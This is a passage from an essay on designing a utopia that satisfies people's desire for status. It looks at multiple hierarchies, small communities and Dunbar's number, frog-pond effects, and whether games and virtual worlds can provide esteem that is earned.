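| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 80 | 71 | 4% | 3% |
| 9 | 90 | 79 | 9% | 6% |
| 40 | 98 | 89 | 33% | 15% |
| 100 | 99 | 92 | 63% | 23% |

With 100 hierarchies, the share of people who are in the top 1 per cent of at least one falls from 63 per cent with no correlation to 39 per cent if the correlation is 0.25, 23 per cent if it is 0.5 and 9 per cent if it is 0.8. The loss falls mainly on people who have little of the shared ingredient. At a correlation of 0.5, someone with more of it than 84 per cent of the population has about a 67 per cent chance of reaching the top 1 per cent somewhere, while someone with more of it than only 16 per cent has a chance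 of less than one in a thousand. A designer who wants to help people like this needs hierarchies that reward quite different qualities, because a hundred that all reward being clever and energetic would do little for them.

People also choose what to practise, so more of them could rank high than the table suggests. One of Friedman's commenters says that people tend to value activities they are good at, and someone who drops the violin for pottery at fifteen may be an admired potter at forty. But practice takes time, so nobody can seriously pursue 100 activities. The essayist Gwern, in *The Melancholy of Subculture Society*, argues that people who try to succeed both in mainstream life and in a demanding hobby take on the work of learning both and don't do well enough at either. For most people, k may be three or four.

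When people choose their hierarchies, they also face stronger rivals. If everyone enters only the hierarchy that suits them best, and each hierarchy ranks only the people who entered it, the average percentile is 50 again. A violinist in the bottom third of her orchestra plays better than nearly everyone in her city, but this helps her only if she compares herself with people who don't play.

### What the outsiders think

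Kaufman's villagers include outsiders in their ranking and place them low, so everyone in a village can feel that they rank high. But the outsiders have their own ranking, in which they place the villagers low.

Suppose that 100 people live in ten villages of ten, and that each village ranks its own members above the other 90 people, whom it treats as equals. In her own village's ranking, the average villager outranks about 95 per cent of everyone else. In any other village's ranking, she outranks about 45 per cent, counting each tie as half. The other villages contain nine times as many people as her own, so if everyone's ranking counts equally, the outsiders' lower rankings completely cancel the gain from her own village, and her average is exactly 50 per cent.

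However, people may care more about some judges' opinions than others'. *Status inequality and status hierarchies* (2024), an article in *L'Année sociologique*, says that research on status often fails to distinguish between how much esteem people receive from everyone and how one individual distributes esteem among others. Kaufman's villages don't change the average rank people receive from everyone, but each villager is ranked highly by the nine people she sees every day. A villager who gives half the weight to her own village and half to everyone else has an average percentile of about 70. She gains whenever she gives her neighbours' opinions more weight than their share of the population.

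A birdwatcher who wants esteem has a good reason to give her birdwatching friends' opinion more weight than outsiders'. Her friends have seen her identify a difficult warbler, while most non-birders have never thought about her skill, so they have no low opinion of it that could cancel her friends' admiration. If she wants to outrank people, she has less reason to discount the outsiders, because she and they each rank higher by their own standards.

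She can't ignore outsiders' opinions altogether, either. Friedman claims that when advertisements make certain clothes a mark of status, people who never see the advertisements lose nothing by not buying the clothes. A commenter answered that other people do see them, and may use the clothes to decide whom to have lunch with, date or pass the ball to. Friedman also separates how a person's status feels from what it lets the person do. The police, for example, treat someone of high standing better whether or not that person cares what the police think. A designer who relies on Kaufman's villages should therefore make sure that outsiders' opinions have few consequences. The villages would also have to keep treating outsiders as people whose claims count, because villagers who are used to ranking outsiders last could easily start ignoring them.

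### How much each place is worth

The calculations so far give every step up the ranking the same value. If some steps are worth more than others, rearranging people can raise or lower their total satisfaction without changing their average rank.

*Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2007) models a contest in which people of differing ability choose how hard to work, and a designer sorts them into status classes by output. Each contestant values their class at the number of people in lower classes minus the number in higher ones. If ten contestants each have a class of their own, the best gets +9, the next +7, and so on down to −9. If the designer honours only the winner and puts everyone else in one class, the winner gets +9 and the other nine get −1 each. The total is zero in both cases, and under any other division, because for every two people in different classes, the higher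 one gains a point and the lower one loses a point.

In Moldovanu and colleagues' model, the designer wants the contestants to produce as much as possible and doesn't care whether they are happy. The top class should always contain just one person. If outstanding talent is rare, it can be best to put everyone else in a single class, but if it is relatively abundant, it is best to give each person a separate class. The second result holds when ability has an increasing failure rate, meaning that the proportion of people reaching a given level of ability who go no further rises with the level. Under that condition, two classes still achieve at least half the output of the best arrangement. If status comes only from differences in prize money, two classes are best.

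This gives a manager good reasons to create more titles, but it gives contestants no reason to welcome them. Their gains and losses in status cancel out, but the effort is still a burden, so as a group they end up worse off by that amount unless they enjoy the work or share in what it produces. Moldovanu and colleagues say the same kind of analysis could serve other goals, and a utopian designer would want the goal to be satisfaction.

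The result then depends on the curve that relates score to satisfaction. In a single ranking of 100 people, scores run from +99 to −99. Suppose that a point below zero hurts twice as much as a point above zero pleases. The average satisfaction is then −25. If the 100 people divide into ten separate rankings of ten, scores run only from +9 to −9, and the average satisfaction rises to −2.5. Each gain in rank is still someone else's loss, but splitting helps because low-ranked people fall less far below zero. Abolishing the rankings would help more, since everyone would score zero. If instead a point above zero pleases twice as much as a point below zero hurts, the single ranking gives an average of +25 and the ten small ones only +2.5, so the designer should keep the single ranking.

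People may respond to their percentile instead of to the number of people above and below them. If so, splitting makes little difference whatever the shape of the curve, because each part of the scale holds about as many people as before. The exception is if people attach special value to being first or last. Ten groups of ten have nine more people in first place than one group of 100, and nine more in last place, so splitting helps if the pleasure of coming first outweighs the pain of coming last.

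Evidence on the shape of the curve is limited. Anderson and colleagues' review found that people will pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it, which suggests that they dislike a low rank more than they enjoy a high one. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) develops a method for putting a money value on what people gain or lose when others learn how they have behaved, and applies it in experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour. Public recognition led people to do more of the desirable thing in every experiment, but high performers gained significantly from the recognition while low performers suffered significant losses.

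Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the part of the study in which participants did a real task for charity, using data from classroom, laboratory and online samples. He reproduced the original results and found them robust. The findings concern behaviour that most people admire, so the low performers may have felt blamed as well as outranked. Losing at chess in public may hurt less than being publicly shown to have done little for charity.

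Losing is still a problem for the plan of multiplying hierarchies. Counting only people's best percentile leaves out all their other results, but someone who does badly in public may not be able to ignore it. If a utopia published everyone's rank in 100 activities, each citizen would have one or two results to be proud of and dozens of poor ones that the neighbours could read. It would do better to publish results only for people who choose to compete, and to let them leave without explanation. However, those at the bottom will tend to leave first, and each departure will put somebody else in last place.

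### When some hierarchies outrank others

People rank activities and groups as well as individuals, so a champion pear-grower may find that her neighbours admire musicians and have no interest in pears. W. David Marx, who writes about status and culture, told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that groups compete for status because belonging to a high-status group raises the status of its members. Kaufman accepts part of this, saying that even someone whose whole social life consists of birdwatching will think of a senator or a film star as having fairly high status. In his view, status within a subculture is added to a person's global status, so at a dance he has his global status plus his status as a dancer. He could enjoy his extra status as a dancer, a Google employee and a member of the effective altruism movement all at once only among people who belonged to all three groups.

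If everyone agrees on which hierarchies matter, much of the gain from having many of them disappears. Suppose that a society has 100 hierarchies but people respect only five. If abilities in different hierarchies are unrelated, a person's chance of being in the top 1 per cent of at least one respected hierarchy is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if people respected all 100. People may still enjoy taking part in the other 95, but success in them means little to anyone who accepts the common ranking.

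Nozick would reply that a common ranking of activities is itself a common weighting, and that people needn't share one. The blogger Grant Slatton similarly argues that no universal scale of status exists, and that we should ask which people give a high-status thing its status. Luxury handbags, for example, impress some people but not him. But he also allows that there is a vague social average, which someone can aim at by trying to impress the typical person. Both observations seem right. People can agree more or less closely about how activities rank, so separate hierarchies will do more good in a society where potters and violinists each privately think their own art is higher than in one where both think the violin is.

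A designer can affect how much people agree on a single ranking. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025), the economist Vlad Tarko accepts Hirsch's point that contests over position become more prominent as societies grow richer. But his model predicts that markets tend to break up the most harmful positional goods into competing hierarchies, while governments often prop up monopoly hierarchies. These are predictions from a model, which Tarko himself calls surprisingly optimistic, and markets can also produce a luxury brand that everybody recognises. Tarko's warning about governments still applies to the utopias in fiction. In Bellamy's, the state alone awards the highest honour, the red ribbon. The published score in Doctorow's novel reduces every kind of achievement to one number, which is the agreed ranking that Friedman most wanted to avoid.

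The structure of hierarchies matters as well as their number. Slatton says that social media influencers' standing depends mostly on how many followers they have, while the followers themselves have almost no standing. In the circle he cares about, people gain standing when others who already have it recognise their skills or projects, so someone with a thousand followers can rank as high as someone with hundreds of thousands. Even if there were 100 hierarchies of influencers, nearly everybody would be a follower in nearly all of them. Circles in which members judge one another's work give more people standing, although a newcomer still has to impress someone already inside.

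People can also ignore the most respected hierarchy more easily if nothing else depends on their rank in it. Everyone in Bellamy's utopia receives the same income, so a citizen who is first in an obscure activity loses no comfort by it. Romantic partners are harder to separate from rank. One of Friedman's commenters pointed out that a man who loses a woman to a higher-status rival can't replace her as easily as he can invent a new hobby. Friedman agreed, and suggested that competition for mates may be a central reason men, at least, care so much about relative status. Other commenters replied that a Harvard actor is especially likely to date another Harvard actor, and that most people find a partner in the end. Status within a circle helps people who choose partners there, but someone who hopes to attract a partner from outside it still has to care which circles outsiders admire.

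## Do small communities give people standing that a large world denies them?

Kaufman's villagers gain status by caring more about their neighbours' opinions than about everyone else's. Some writers propose making this easier by shrinking the group people compare themselves with to a few dozen or a few hundred people they know. Dividing a population this way doesn't change the average relative rank, so small communities can help only if respect from people one knows is worth more than the same rank among strangers, or if each member of a small group has more influence.

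### Competing with six billion people

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people live in a world too large for their minds. *Dunbar's Function* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from a calculation by Robin Dunbar, who compared the size of primates' groups with the relative size of their neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Neocortex size accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in group size among 36 primate genera, and extending the trend to humans gave a group of 148. Yudkowsky calls a literal reading of this number "more or less bogus" and also looks at other groups. Hutterite farming communities split at 150 because they find peer pressure stops working beyond that size. A hunter-gatherer band typically has 30 to 50 members. In the online game World of Warcraft, guilds of 50 had the closest ties among members, and in Ultima Online the most common guild size was 60.

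Some of these figures come from Life With Alacrity's *The Dunbar Number as a Limit to Group Sizes*, a blog post based largely on its author's experience of running companies and online forums. He thinks creative groups work best with about 45 to 50 active members, because people in larger groups spend too much time maintaining relationships. One of his company's games repeatedly grew past 150 active players and then shrank as quarrels drove people out.

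Yudkowsky argues that people in large societies lose influence. An employee may have to obey a rule without being able to talk to whoever made it, whereas even a child with tyrannical parents can argue with them in person. People also suffer from what he calls an illusion of increased competition. They will probably never meet Bill Gates or Angelina Jolie, but they see the very rich and the very beautiful in the media so often that such people seem to make up much of the world.

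Yudkowsky's remedy depends on how many things there are to be good at. He calls a specialisation natural if it would arise even without an oversupply of people trying to enter the field. Newton could specialise in physics, but a modern physicist has to pick a part of it, such as quantum field theory, because nobody can master the whole. Becoming the best in the world at playing tennis with a football would be an artificial specialisation. He thinks the modern world has far more than 50 natural specialisations but far fewer than six billion, roughly the world's population when he wrote.

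If N people divide themselves among S natural specialisations, and each person can be the best in only one, then at most a fraction S/N of them can be the best at something. In a community of 50 people with 25 specialisations, that fraction is half. In a world of six billion people with 100,000 specialisations, it is one in 60,000. Yudkowsky hopes that people will become more intelligent and develop new specialisations faster than the population grows. Communities could then expand until humanity formed a single one, so he thinks small communities suit present minds but are not a permanent ideal.

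This test helps with the plan to multiply hierarchies because it separates contests that people would take seriously from titles invented to make a winner. But a small group also has fewer specialisations. A band of fifty can use a healer and a toolmaker but has little use for quantum field theory. If a member took up the subject anyway, she would be the best physicist there, but nobody around her could judge how good she was.

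In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his advice to people who imagine utopias, Yudkowsky recommends changing people's surroundings before changing their minds. This explains why he would rather shrink the group people compare themselves with than cure their envy. He also says that nobody should plan citizens' lives for them, so people would have to find their own groups rather than have a government assign them to villages where they would excel. And he warns against making humans compete with vastly superior beings, such as the machines in Banks's Culture. A village's best doctor would lose much of her standing if a machine nearby could cure everyone.

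### Being appreciated and being on top

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls considers self-respect perhaps the most important of the goods that people want whatever else they want. It consists of a conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out and confidence in one's ability to do so. People find these hard to keep up if nobody they respect appreciates what they do. Rawls thinks it is normally enough to belong to at least one association whose members publicly affirm one's activities. The activities need not show great excellence, as long as they suit the members' abilities and wants, so an amateur choir can support the self-respect of singers who are not good enough to sing professionally.

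Every singer in the choir can have this kind of appreciation, because none of them has to be first. Rawls also expects a society with many associations to divide into groups that rarely compare themselves with one another, which makes inequalities less painful to see. He bases self-respect on publicly guaranteed equal citizenship as well, so a person whose choir thinks little of her still has the same rights as its best soprano. His scheme therefore provides recognition through law and esteem through voluntary groups, but it has little to offer someone whom no group appreciates.

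Rank is harder to provide, because someone has to accept the low places. In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), the economist Robert Frank argues that the people at the top of a group in effect pay those below them to stay. Suppose one worker produces goods worth 100 a day and a colleague produces 60, but their employer pays them 90 and 70. The more productive worker could earn 100 in a firm of her equals, but she would no longer outrank anybody, so she gives up 10 to keep her place. Her colleague could earn 60 among his equals, and he accepts the lower place for an extra 10.

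Frank's evidence is that pay within firms varies less than productivity. Employers may have other reasons for narrowing pay differences, since they often can't measure each person's output and large gaps can spoil cooperation. His point about consent would still apply to a utopia. If weaker members can leave a village freely, its strongest members have to give them a reason to stay. In a society where everyone already has enough money, they might do this by teaching, doing dull chores or taking an interest in other people's work. They wouldn't have to offer anything in return for their rank if the weaker members couldn't leave.

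Gwern defends subcultures by imagining a world with a single culture that ranked everyone by lifetime earnings. A talent for cooking or the piano would count for nothing there, and most people would be miserable. A programmer who cares only about the community around one programming language, or an editor who commits to the English Wikipedia, has a few thousand rivals instead of hundreds of millions. Gwern says that even someone at the bottom of Wikipedia's hierarchy can be content if they know where they stand. Other editors may know that person's name and praise work that outsiders wouldn't understand. On this view, people suffer from not knowing their rank as well as from ranking low, and a small group can end that uncertainty for all its members at once. Gwern offers this as a plausible account and concedes that dividing a culture may also divide the status available in it.

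### Respect from people one knows

Anderson, Kraus and colleagues (2011), in *The Local Ladder Effect*, tested whether respect in face-to-face groups predicts well-being better than income or education does. They first studied 80 members of 12 student groups, such as sororities and officer-training units. They measured standing by combining members' ratings of one another, their self-ratings and the number of leadership posts each had held. Standing predicted well-being with a standardised coefficient of .35, compared with .02 for family income relative to the group. A survey of 315 adults, who rated their own standing in their three most important groups, gave a similar result.

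An experiment with 228 people then tested whether a sense of standing affects well-being. Some participants compared themselves with people who had no respect or influence in any of their groups, and others with people who had a great deal of both. Those who compared themselves with the people lacking respect and influence reported higher well-being. The same kind of comparison in wealth, education and jobs made no difference to the well-being of other participants. This research also included the 116 business students whose happiness rose or fell with their status after graduation. The coefficient linking the two changes was .22.

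These are good reasons to think that respect from people one meets matters more than income. They don't show that small groups make people happier than large ones, because none of the studies compared groups of different sizes. In the student groups, the researchers compared each person with the rest of the same group, so they found that the more respected members were happier than the less respected ones, and a village would have members of both kinds.

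People in the survey who reported high standing in one group also tended to report it in the other two, which weakens the hope that those who fail in one group will succeed in another. The reported consistency across groups (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.62) implies an average correlation of about 0.35, between the 0.25 and 0.5 used in the calculations for separate hierarchies. Part of this correlation may only reflect how favourably people rate themselves in general.

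When Anderson and colleagues controlled for how accepted people felt in their groups, the survey's coefficient for standing fell from .30 to .09, which can't be reliably distinguished from zero. They conclude that respected people are happier partly because they feel accepted. But acceptance could also explain most of the link between standing and happiness, which fits badly with Anderson's later review, where status predicted well-being even after researchers controlled for acceptance. If acceptance is what matters, a small community could be good for members whom nobody especially admires, provided that the others welcome them.

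### Knowing that the pond is small

The best cook in a village of fifty presumably knows that there are better cooks elsewhere, but experiments suggest that this spoils the pleasure less than one might expect. Zell and Alicke (2010), in *The Local Dominance Effect in Self-Evaluation*, review studies in which comparisons with a few individuals influenced people's judgements of themselves more than comparisons with large groups. In a typical study, students take a test and receive invented results, which give their rank among five people and their position in a much larger population. Their rank among the five affects their view of their own ability more than their position in the population does, even though the latter is better evidence of that ability. In a student replication that tested verbal ability, Rozgonjuk found that the wider result had no effect once people knew their local one.

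*Mere Categorization and the Frog-Pond Effect* describes an experiment that put the two comparisons in conflict. The researchers randomly split each session of ten students into two groups of five. Some students learned that they had come fifth of the ten but last in their own group, and others that they had come sixth of the ten but first in theirs. The students who came sixth rated themselves higher. The researchers argue that people quickly classify a place in a small group as good or bad and then pay less attention to their standing in the wider group.

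Local rank can therefore please people who know how little it means, at least just after a test. But nobody admired the students in these experiments, so the results concern how people judge themselves, not whether others esteem them. The students who came sixth were also mistaken, since they had done worse by the better measure. A utopia could exploit this mistake, but the village cook doesn't need to make it. She can correctly believe that she cooks better than anyone else in the village and that her neighbours love her food, and she would be wrong only if she assumed that a famous restaurant would hire her.

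The effect lasts longer in schools. The psychologist Herbert Marsh named it the big-fish-little-pond effect. Equally able students tend to rate their academic ability lower when their schoolmates are abler. Marsh and Hau (2003) tested this on 103,558 fifteen-year-olds in 26 countries, who took the same achievement tests and answered the same questions about how good they were at schoolwork. In all 26 countries, after controlling for students' own achievement, those at schools with higher average achievement tended to rate their ability lower, with an average standardised coefficient of −.20. Parents and schools influence which school a student attends, so these data alone can't prove that schoolmates cause the difference, but the experiments with invented ranks make it more likely.

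Many students know whether their school is selective. In a study of Hong Kong schools, Marsh and his colleagues found that students took some pride in attending a good school, but lost more by comparing themselves with their classmates. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Ethan Zell and Tara Lesick found that the effect was stronger for very high achievers in very low-ranked groups and for very low achievers in very high-ranked groups. If so, the people who gain most from a small pond would be those far more able than the others in it.

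Higher standing in a weaker group is a doubtful benefit for people who want to get better. A violinist who joins a weak orchestra may think more highly of her playing, but she has fewer colleagues to learn from and fewer listeners who can hear what she does well. But confidence also affects what people attempt. The sociologist James Davis (1966) found that American college men's grades influenced their choice of career more than the quality of their college did, so some able students at strong colleges may have given up careers they would have pursued if they had gone to weaker ones.

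Local success may also leave a person's sense of their place in the wider world unchanged. Becoming the best cook in the village, for example, will not give worldwide standing to someone who wants it. *Subjective Social Status and Well-Being* (2015) reports that people's judgements of their status fell into two groups, comparisons with people close to them and comparisons with people in general.

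### Does the proposal need Dunbar's number?

Researchers still disagree about whether human brains set a natural group size. In *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated Dunbar's calculation with more data and with methods that allow for species' common ancestry. One statistical approach gave average human group sizes of 69 to 109, and another gave 16 to 42. The 95 per cent confidence intervals ran from 4 to 520 for the first and from 2 to 336 for the second. The researchers concluded that specifying a single number is futile.

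Dunbar, in *Dunbar's number*, replied that they had used the wrong kind of regression. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, underestimates the slope when researchers can't measure the predictor (here, brain size) exactly. Dunbar prefers reduced major axis regression, which divides the ordinary slope by the correlation between the two variables. If the correlation is .5, the slope doubles. The choice matters because humans have unusually large brains for primates, so the prediction comes from the far end of the line. Dunbar says the same data predict a human group size of 71 by the standard method and 158 by his.

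The critics answered in The Conversation's *Why we dispute Dunbar's number* that his method overcorrects. When they applied it to their own data, it gave an average group size of about 290 using all primates and about 404 using only monkeys and apes. They added that people often quote this average as a maximum. *Dunbar's Number*, an anthropological critique, objects to the whole approach, arguing that brain physiology alone can't explain how humans manage social information.

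In *The social brain hypothesis* (2024), Dunbar says that critics should calculate the human figure from apes alone, and that 23 studies of personal networks and communities have confirmed an average of about 150. He describes relationships as forming layers of roughly 5, 15, 50 and 150 people, with considerable differences between individuals. In *Unpacking social complexity* (2025), he is still responding to what he considers misunderstandings of his theory. His network evidence is more relevant to humans than an extrapolation from monkeys and apes, but it mostly concerns how many relationships a person keeps up, not how large a village should be.

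A Londoner may also have 150 friends and acquaintances, but many of them have never met one another, so her colleagues may never hear what her choir thinks of her. In a village, the people who hear a woman sing also work with her and know her family. Small communities can give people standing only if members know enough about one another to judge fairly, and if they compare themselves mostly with one another. Neither condition requires a group of exactly 150. A designer could start with communities of various sizes and let them divide when members feel crowded, much as the Hutterites do.

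### Reputation, exit and famous strangers

People in a small community know each other well enough to notice good deeds, but also to remember bad ones. Hutterites keep their communities small so that peer pressure will work, and a man who disgraces himself there at twenty may still be reminded of it at sixty. Gwern quotes a conversation in which the technologist Jaron Lanier says that gang members in Oakland are less likely to fight when they belong to several overlapping hierarchies. The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees that insults matter less to people who have standing elsewhere, and suspects that freedom from the village and the clan has made people more peaceful. A defender of small communities can reply that people can belong to more than one, though neighbours who see only part of a person's life will know her less well.

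Another reply is that unhappy members can leave. Yudkowsky observes that discontented hunter-gatherers could start a new band with their friends, while modern workers depend on expensive equipment and a web of contacts that a new company can't easily copy. A rich utopia could give everyone the equipment, but it could not give newcomers the trust that takes years to earn. *Fun Theory in EverQuest* describes small groups in an online game whose members can leave and join another group, because the roles are so well understood that a stranger can fill one at once. Esteem that rests on long acquaintance is harder to transfer. A new village might ask the old one for a reference, but then a bad reputation would follow people who moved. If villages kept no records, a thief could start afresh as easily as someone who had only been unpopular.

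Some of the people who leave will be the most talented. Good violinists want to play with one another, and a village that loses its best players also loses its best judges of playing. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that people don't mind having richer neighbours, since so many move to rich countries. Another answered that migrants go for the opportunities, and that some he knew in Canada had been despondent for a while because their relative position had dropped even as their income rose. Migrants today often have to choose between income and rank. They wouldn't have to if every community in a utopia were equally rich, so present migration is weak evidence of where people would live there.

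Small communities can also grow apart. Gwern remarks that an American fan of Japanese animation has more in common with a Japanese fan than with an American evangelical, and that the two Americans may not agree even about evolution. This does not much trouble Gwern, because states shed a lot of blood to create large uniform cultures. Gwern hopes that subcultures can respect one another and live side by side without mutual understanding. They would still have to settle matters that affect them all, and Rawls's equal citizenship seems a safer basis for that than mutual respect. Isolation can damage judgement as well. Gwern suspects that people who master a field are especially likely to overrate its importance, and if they are judged only by one another, nobody can correct them. Outside critics could, but they would also expose members to comparison with the wider world again.

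News of famous people might still make people in a small community feel outclassed. Zell and Alicke found that people who know their wider rank largely ignore it, but this may not apply to famous people, because the wider rank in those experiments was a statistic. The effect they describe is that a few individuals influence people more than a large aggregate does, and a star on a screen is an individual. A village singer might forget that she ranks in the middle of the national population and still feel outclassed after hearing one great recording. The village could ban recordings, but it would then have to do without great music. Including more ordinary people in the news would be less drastic, and would correct the false impression that Yudkowsky describes without hiding anyone.

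Small communities might not help the most ambitious people. One of Yudkowsky's readers, writing about academic life, said that the most competitive scholars he knew already tended to think of the whole world as other high-achieving academics and some debris. These scholars compare themselves with a small group, but it includes the people most likely to beat them.

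## Can games and virtual worlds provide standing that is earned?

Scholars this competitive might settle for a game if it were hard enough and other able people took it seriously. Games could also help a village of fifty, which has few things to be good at, because anyone can invent a new game. Yudkowsky would call many of these games artificial specialisations, like playing tennis with a football. A designer therefore needs to know whether people can earn real esteem by succeeding at something nobody needed to do.

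### The Grasshopper's utopia

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits retells Aesop's fable and sides with the grasshopper, who played all summer, over the ant, who worked. He defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition has three parts, which Hurka and Tasioulas illustrate with golf in *Games and the Good* (2006). The player pursues a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, so a golfer can't carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. The player accepts the rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would rather have the machine. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian (2026), Suits says that adding needless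 obstacles seems irrational everywhere else but "absolutely essential" in games.

On this definition, nobody can win by cheating. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, quotes Suits's argument that a person can't really win a game without playing it, or play it without obeying the rules. A golfer who secretly drops the ball into the hole by hand hasn't won, even if people applaud her.

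Suits imagines a utopia where a telepathic button meets every need the moment it arises, and where people know everything and have perfect mental health. They have no reason to do anything as a means to something else, so he argues that they would play games, and that a life of games is the ideal of existence. Old jobs would become games too. One of his characters builds houses by carpentry, although he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. The obstacles he faces are now unnecessary, so his carpentry fits Suits's definition of a game.

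Several critics think Suits claims too much. *Suits' Utopia and Human Sports* (2019) allows that utopians could play games, but calls it obviously false that they inevitably would. Friends might spend an afternoon talking, for example, without setting themselves any obstacle. Erspamer and Ridge find a contradiction in Suits' book, because games need inefficiency and Suits defines inefficiency in a way that makes it impossible in utopia. A different definition would probably solve this, since carrying a golf ball to the hole is easier than hitting it there whether or not anyone is short of time. Yorke raises the more fundamental objection that life without needs would differ so much from ours that we can't know what its games would be like, and so have no reason to think them ideal. According to the philosopher John Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Yorke starts by doubting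 that anyone could design games good enough to prevent boredom in such a world.

A designer who wants to satisfy the desire for status needs people to play games and care who plays well, and they already do. Suits offers little to someone who craves status, because he gives all his utopians perfect mental health. But on his account, as Yorke summarises it, a sport requires a wide following and enough stability to support teachers and coaches, as well as physical skill. The designer will need that following too, because someone who invents a game that only she plays may become very good at it, but nobody else can tell. A public that understands a new game may take generations to form, even if the designer writes its rules in an afternoon.

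Suits ends the book worrying about whether his players could carry on. A Research Outreach article (2020) on the philosopher Deborah Vossen describes two futures that the Grasshopper foresees. People who think life is worth living only if they are useful might realise that their work is just a game and vanish "as though they had never been". Or they might persuade themselves that the world still needs their labour. This second future is a problem for earned esteem, because neighbours would admire a carpenter partly for housing people who would have had houses anyway. Vossen hopes that magnificent games could prevent both futures. Players in her games aim to be "in the zone", and one obstacle they have to overcome is thinking about their own specialness, so the games would train people out of wanting status instead of supplying it.

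It is hard to say how serious the worry is. Football fans admire a great goal even though they know nobody needs the ball to be in the net, but most of them also have jobs or families that depend on them. Yorke compares Suits's first utopians to people who have just retired, some of whom flourish while others find everything pointless. He reads Suits as describing a troubled first generation and a later one that has learned to enjoy the games. The first includes some "ludic luddites" who would get rid of the labour-saving machines. Games might then satisfy people who grew up with them better than people who lost their careers.

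### Why people admire good players

The philosopher Thomas Hurka, who wrote the first half of *Games and the Good*, tries to explain why good players deserve admiration. He thinks reaching a goal is an achievement only if it is difficult, so tying a shoelace isn't one for most people. Part of the difficulty comes from the number of smaller goals needed along the way. In his simplified model, each goal is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal that was a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth 7 units. Suppose instead that a player reaches four small goals, uses them in pairs to reach two larger ones, and uses those to reach a final goal. The small goals are worth 1 each, the larger ones 3 each and the final one 7, for a total of 17.

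A player who does everything right but loses through bad luck doesn't get the 7 units for the final goal, but she still has the other 10. Only one of two opponents can come first, but both can achieve something, and each makes the other's task harder and so more impressive. If Hurka is right, games can provide esteem for many more players than can come first.

John Tasioulas, who wrote the second half of *Games and the Good*, argues that the main good in games is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen objects to the emphasis on achievement because difficulty is commonplace. Hurka (2022) finds this objection puzzling. Esteem doesn't require difficulty to be rare. Hurka is, however, puzzled by which difficulties people admire. They respect weightlifters but not winners of pie-eating contests, and he wonders whether this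 is only because weightlifting is older. If admiration depends on tradition, champions of a newly invented game won't be admired until the game has been around for longer.

Hurka also thinks that players deserve less honour than people who do equally difficult things that matter. He says we should admire the chess champion Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. In Suits's utopia, someone could play at being a doctor by following all the procedures doctors use today, even though pressing a button would cure the patients. Its citizens could therefore earn real esteem, but never the kind a liberator deserves, because nobody there needs liberating. Hurka (2019) adds in the New Statesman that achievement is only one of several goods, along with pleasure, understanding and love.

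Most players never achieve anything outstanding by the usual measures. Burke (2021), in *'A vision of paradise lost'*, complains that philosophers of sport identify excellence with results, which leaves out nearly everyone. He has played about 400 rounds of golf with the same friends over two decades, and they have never kept score. They try shots that a golfer worried about the score would avoid, and sometimes they succeed. Burke still mentions that three of the group have made a hole-in-one on the short sixth. People can evidently remember and admire a good shot without ranking the person who hit it, but this kind of golf doesn't satisfy a friend who wants to be first.

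### Starting again in a virtual world

In a 2001 study of EverQuest, an online fantasy game with its own economy, the economist Edward Castronova noted that all players start with no money and the same minimal abilities, and choose their skills and appearance instead of inheriting them. Someone with little standing in ordinary life could start again there among people who don't know about it. In *Exodus to the Virtual World* (2007), Castronova predicts that many people will move much of their lives into such worlds because the designers work hard to make them enjoyable, and that governments will have to learn from those designers.

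The equal start doesn't last, because players with more free time advance faster and some people buy what others have earned. Castronova calculated from sales outside the game that an hour of play in EverQuest produced goods worth about $3.42. A player who buys a powerful character gets credit for somebody else's achievement. A utopia could reduce both problems by giving everyone plenty of free time and tying characters to the people who developed them, but talented players would still pull ahead.

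In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher argues that a world without work could be a good one. In an earlier talk on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), he grants that people get much of their self-worth from their jobs and suggests that, if machines take those jobs, the best hope for meaning may lie in games and virtual worlds. His idea of a virtual life includes low-stakes activities that don't require a headset, such as a game of chess in a park.

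Danaher, in *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life*, rejects the common assumption that a virtual life would be less meaningful, or not meaningful at all, and he is surely right about some achievements. If forty players defeat a virtual dragon by following one player's plan, she really did devise that plan, and the other thirty-nine are real people who know she did. They esteem her for something she actually did, whereas Nozick's experience machine would give her only the experience of doing it. The low stakes remain a problem for people like Gurgeh, the bored champion in Banks's novel.

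The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), imagines a "solved world" in which machines do everything better than people. He recognises that the desire for relative standing could keep people striving even then. He also discusses artificial purposes, which people adopt to have something to aim at. Such a purpose can include reaching the goal by one's own efforts. If a golfer aims to put the ball in the hole herself, a machine could do it more reliably, but it couldn't achieve her aim for her or win her the esteem of her neighbours by playing in her place.

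A person may find a purpose she has just chosen too arbitrary to care about, because she can drop it at any time. Bostrom considers technology that would make her care, but he also thinks that relationships and traditions could give people purposes. A goalkeeper, for example, can't stop trying without letting her team down. Playing in a team or club would therefore give someone in a utopia a stronger reason to try than playing alone, and other people would notice how well she does.

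### How games share out standing

Games can divide people into smaller contests. A league with ten divisions of ten players, which promotes two and relegates two at each boundary, has eighteen promotions and eighteen relegations every season. Most players face opponents close to their own level and have something to gain or lose until late in the season. Handicaps let unequal players compete. In golf, a handicap depends on the best eight of a player's last twenty scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the course, so a weak player who plays unusually well can beat a strong one who doesn't, although both still know who is the better golfer.

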